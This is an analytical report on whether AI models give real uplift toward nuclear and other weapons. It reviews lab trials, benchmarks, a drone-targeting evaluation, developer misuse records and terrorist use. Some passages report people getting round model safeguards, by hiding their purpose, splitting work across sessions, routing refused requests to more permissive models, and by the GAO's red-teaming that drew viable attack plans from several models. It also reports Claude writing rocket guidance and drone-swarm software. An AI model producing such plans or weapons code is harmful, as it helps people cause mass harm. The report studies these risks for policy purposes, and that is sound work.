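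The AI group did get further with the work. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Some of its members might have finished with more time, and a real group could spend months or years on the work.

Specialists had expected growing cells to depend most on a mentor, because it takes sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People can evidently learn some supposedly tacit skills from videos, which counts against a strong version of Olvera's argument. The results also suggest that AI had less to add where good demonstrations were already free.

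### Clumsy hands or wrong answers

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, cast doubt on the initial impression that the low success rates were evidence of tacit knowledge being the obstacle. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting the laboratory work for that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method of joining them, which takes analysis but no manual skill.

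The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the rest. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces, and according to the notebooks, only 29 people used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. The 12 who finished are 41 percent of those 29. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

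The 29 may have been more capable than the others, who might have done worse than 41 percent even with the right pieces. Still, part of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was a lack of correct explicit knowledge, which better models can supply. The AI group completed four of the five tasks more often than the internet group did, and the exception was the DNA task.

Novices gained much more from AI in desk work than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who answered biology questions and wrote code with and without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The models were about as old as those in the laboratory trial, so a model that triples a novice's right answers may give much less help with finishing an experiment.

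*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial run by the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use o1, an OpenAI model already old when the results came out. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, as did one of the five without. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes and the other group had two or three (the paper's counts are inconsistent).

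The Los Alamos researchers also watched how people used the models. An earlier version that could talk and process video kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later model did not make this error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. These are faults of particular products, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

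### From biology to nuclear work

The trials would make AI look more useful than it would be to someone building a nuclear device. Participants in the large trial could attempt each task as often as they liked and received results on their DNA within a day. A group with one stock of stolen material could practise on substitutes, but it could not start again once it had used up the real material. The trials also used standard techniques that thousands of laboratories use and describe in public, so the models had plenty to learn from, which would not be the case for nuclear weapons work.

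Other features of the study probably made AI look less useful. The participants worked alone, could not study the subject outside the sessions and had only four hours of training in using AI. A real group could divide up the work, study full time and look for a member with workshop experience. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture, even though that is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. But more practice might not have helped much, since the heaviest users of AI did no better at growing cells than the others.

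Many nuclear specialists expect AI to mainly help people who are already skilled, and if they are right, novices are also the wrong people to study. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not notice the error. METR wants researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts, but warns that these trials will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at original work is harder to define.

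The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so the trial is a poor guide to whether a novice could carry out a biological attack from scratch. It is a better guide to what a group that already has fissile material could do with it. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, whereas the raw materials of a biological threat are common in nature, so skill is one of the main barriers. But if the chance of obtaining material and the chance of having the skill to use it multiply, a gain in skill still raises the nuclear risk in proportion.

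On balance, the trials give reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 could have turned an untrained person into a competent nuclear technician. They provide little evidence about what a small team with some engineering experience could do with the models of late 2026. Developers released four new frontier models while the large trial was running, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for an AI company, but it took four people more than a year. Such results will therefore usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

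### Choosing the next experiment

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that much of weapons designers' skill was judgement, such as knowing which problem mattered and when to trust a result. Researchers have recently found ways to test whether AI has similar judgement in other fields.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test proposed an experiment, a second AI system wrote the code and ran it, and the first model read the results and decided what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts to reach the same score (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

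This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months, and that rate shows no sign of increasing. A group with scarce material would benefit from an adviser that wasted few experiments, but it would care more about whether the final product worked. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, whereas a group building a nuclear device would get little such feedback before using it.

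Models do less well on laboratory science. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests how well models design experiments on computer copies of real laboratories, and the best model averages below 50 points out of 100. Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. The same model had outperformed the human experts in *TasteVal*, so good judgement in AI research does not seem to carry over fully to physical experiments.

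*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests a more routine skill, adapting a published laboratory procedure and working out how the change affects later steps. Its 149 tasks come from changes that scientists actually made. Claude Opus 5 scored 59 percent, and the other eight models scored between 34 and 47 percent. The scores alone don't show how a good technician would do, but they suggest that in 2026 a novice could still get a plausible procedure with a mistake in it from an AI model.

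In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. Novices can ask for revisions too, but they often won't know when an answer needs one.

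### Software that moves machines

A model that controlled machines well enough could replace manual skill instead of teaching it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers one narrow version of this, in which models wrote software to steer a simulated drone towards a vehicle. A model could study each flight and revise its code, up to a limit of 12 launches. Software by Claude Opus 5 hit the target on 80 percent of flights in the easiest setting and 20 percent across all nine settings. None of the models could reliably hit a camouflaged or evasive target.

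AI is well suited to steering a drone because engineers can simulate flight easily and score each attempt automatically. A robot doing delicate workshop tasks would also have to deal with friction, wear and parts that do not quite fit, which simulations represent less well. Anthropic acknowledges that nothing substitutes for testing real hardware, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now.

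If robots became good at unfamiliar manual work, a group could manage with fewer skilled recruits. It would still need the robot, a workshop and someone who could tell when the robot was doing the job badly.

### What weapons developers have used AI for

Developers' records of misuse provide some evidence of what people have done with AI, rather than what they could do with it in a trial. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. None of these areas is nuclear, but one is conventional weapons, with six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Claude to work on the weapons themselves.

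| Who used Claude | What they already had | What AI sped up | How far the work had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Rocket hardware and engineering experience | Guidance software | A test flight that apparently failed |
| A freelance team in Russia | Drone electronics and ties to a university | Software for a swarm of armed drones | Simulations and trials on real circuit boards |
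| A user in China with apparent links to a weapons manufacturer | Industry knowledge | A specification and a proposal of over 200 pages | Documents seeking official approval |
| A military researcher in China | Links to military research institutes | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions of the software |

The Yemeni case is the most informative about practical work. The cell had three rocket and missile programmes and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

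This supports part of Allison and Herzog's argument, since a model did work that a weapons programme would otherwise have had to hire people to do. However, the people using it already knew about rockets and had hardware to put the software into. AI seems to have shortened one part of a project that was under way for other reasons. Once the cell had an explanation for the failure, it could also fire another rocket, and most weapons programmes have learned by repeating tests in this way.

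In hacking, by contrast, Anthropic reports that individuals have sustained campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. This is probably because a cyberattack is done almost entirely on computers, so a model can carry out most of the steps itself. A nuclear weapons project includes some computer work, such as calculation and planning, but much of the work is physical. The hacking cases are more directly relevant to the security of nuclear sites, which concerned the specialists the Frontier Model Forum consulted.

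In another of the Russian cases, a procurement manager used Claude to find foreign suppliers of goods with both civilian and military uses and to draft paperwork, partly to get round European export controls. Most of the individual requests looked ordinary. Decades ago, Libya and Pakistan relied on large networks of people for similar purchasing, so AI could make such efforts cheaper. But commercial suppliers do not sell fissile material, and the equipment Libya bought was of little value because Libya could not use it.

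### Terrorist groups

Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria, is the clearest case of a terrorist group using AI. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, who said the group had begun using AI years earlier. According to Juelich, the group has made AI part of both its combat operations and its daily routine.

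Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and they cannot know how their attacks would have gone without AI. But their accounts make it hard to argue that armed groups are too isolated or set in their ways to adopt it. Bajema and Zarka's interviewees said that terrorists mostly stick to methods they know, which could still be true if AI is making a familiar kind of fighting more effective. Nothing about Boko Haram's use of AI suggests an interest in nuclear weapons.

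Juelich also cites a November 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. Its investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. As in Gupta and colleagues' smuggling study, a written plan leaves all the practical work undone. But a bombing takes far less practical work than a nuclear weapon and requires no rare material, so AI may add to the advantages that conventional weapons already had for most terrorists.

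The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), which Juelich co-wrote, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The paper starts from the threats that developers and government institutes already treat as credible, which are cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Its omission of nuclear weapons therefore reflects a widely shared ranking of the dangers and is not separate evidence for that ranking.

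### What developers can and cannot see

Anthropic's account may lack a nuclear category for several reasons. Perhaps nobody tried to use Claude for a nuclear weapon, or Claude refused and the user gave up. Someone may have hidden their purpose well enough to escape notice. Anthropic may also have found a case and told only the government, since it says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. Its nuclear classifier would probably have caught a persistent and careless user, but perhaps not a careful one.

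In the conventional weapons cases, the Yemeni cell was careful to hide what its software was for and to split the work across many sessions, so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that ran without Claude, which it could keep using after the ban.

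A developer also cannot see what its users do with other models. In one of the biological cases, Anthropic banned a network that resold access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the service so that requests Claude would probably refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. People can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer cannot see their conversations. The military researcher in China was already using a privately hosted model alongside Claude.

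Anthropic's cases are also slightly out of date. Apart from one case of copying a model, none involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases, like the laboratory trials, show what people did with weaker systems. Evidence about groups that avoid the large developers will have to come from police, intelligence agencies and interviews like Juelich's, though very secretive groups are the least likely to appear in these sources.
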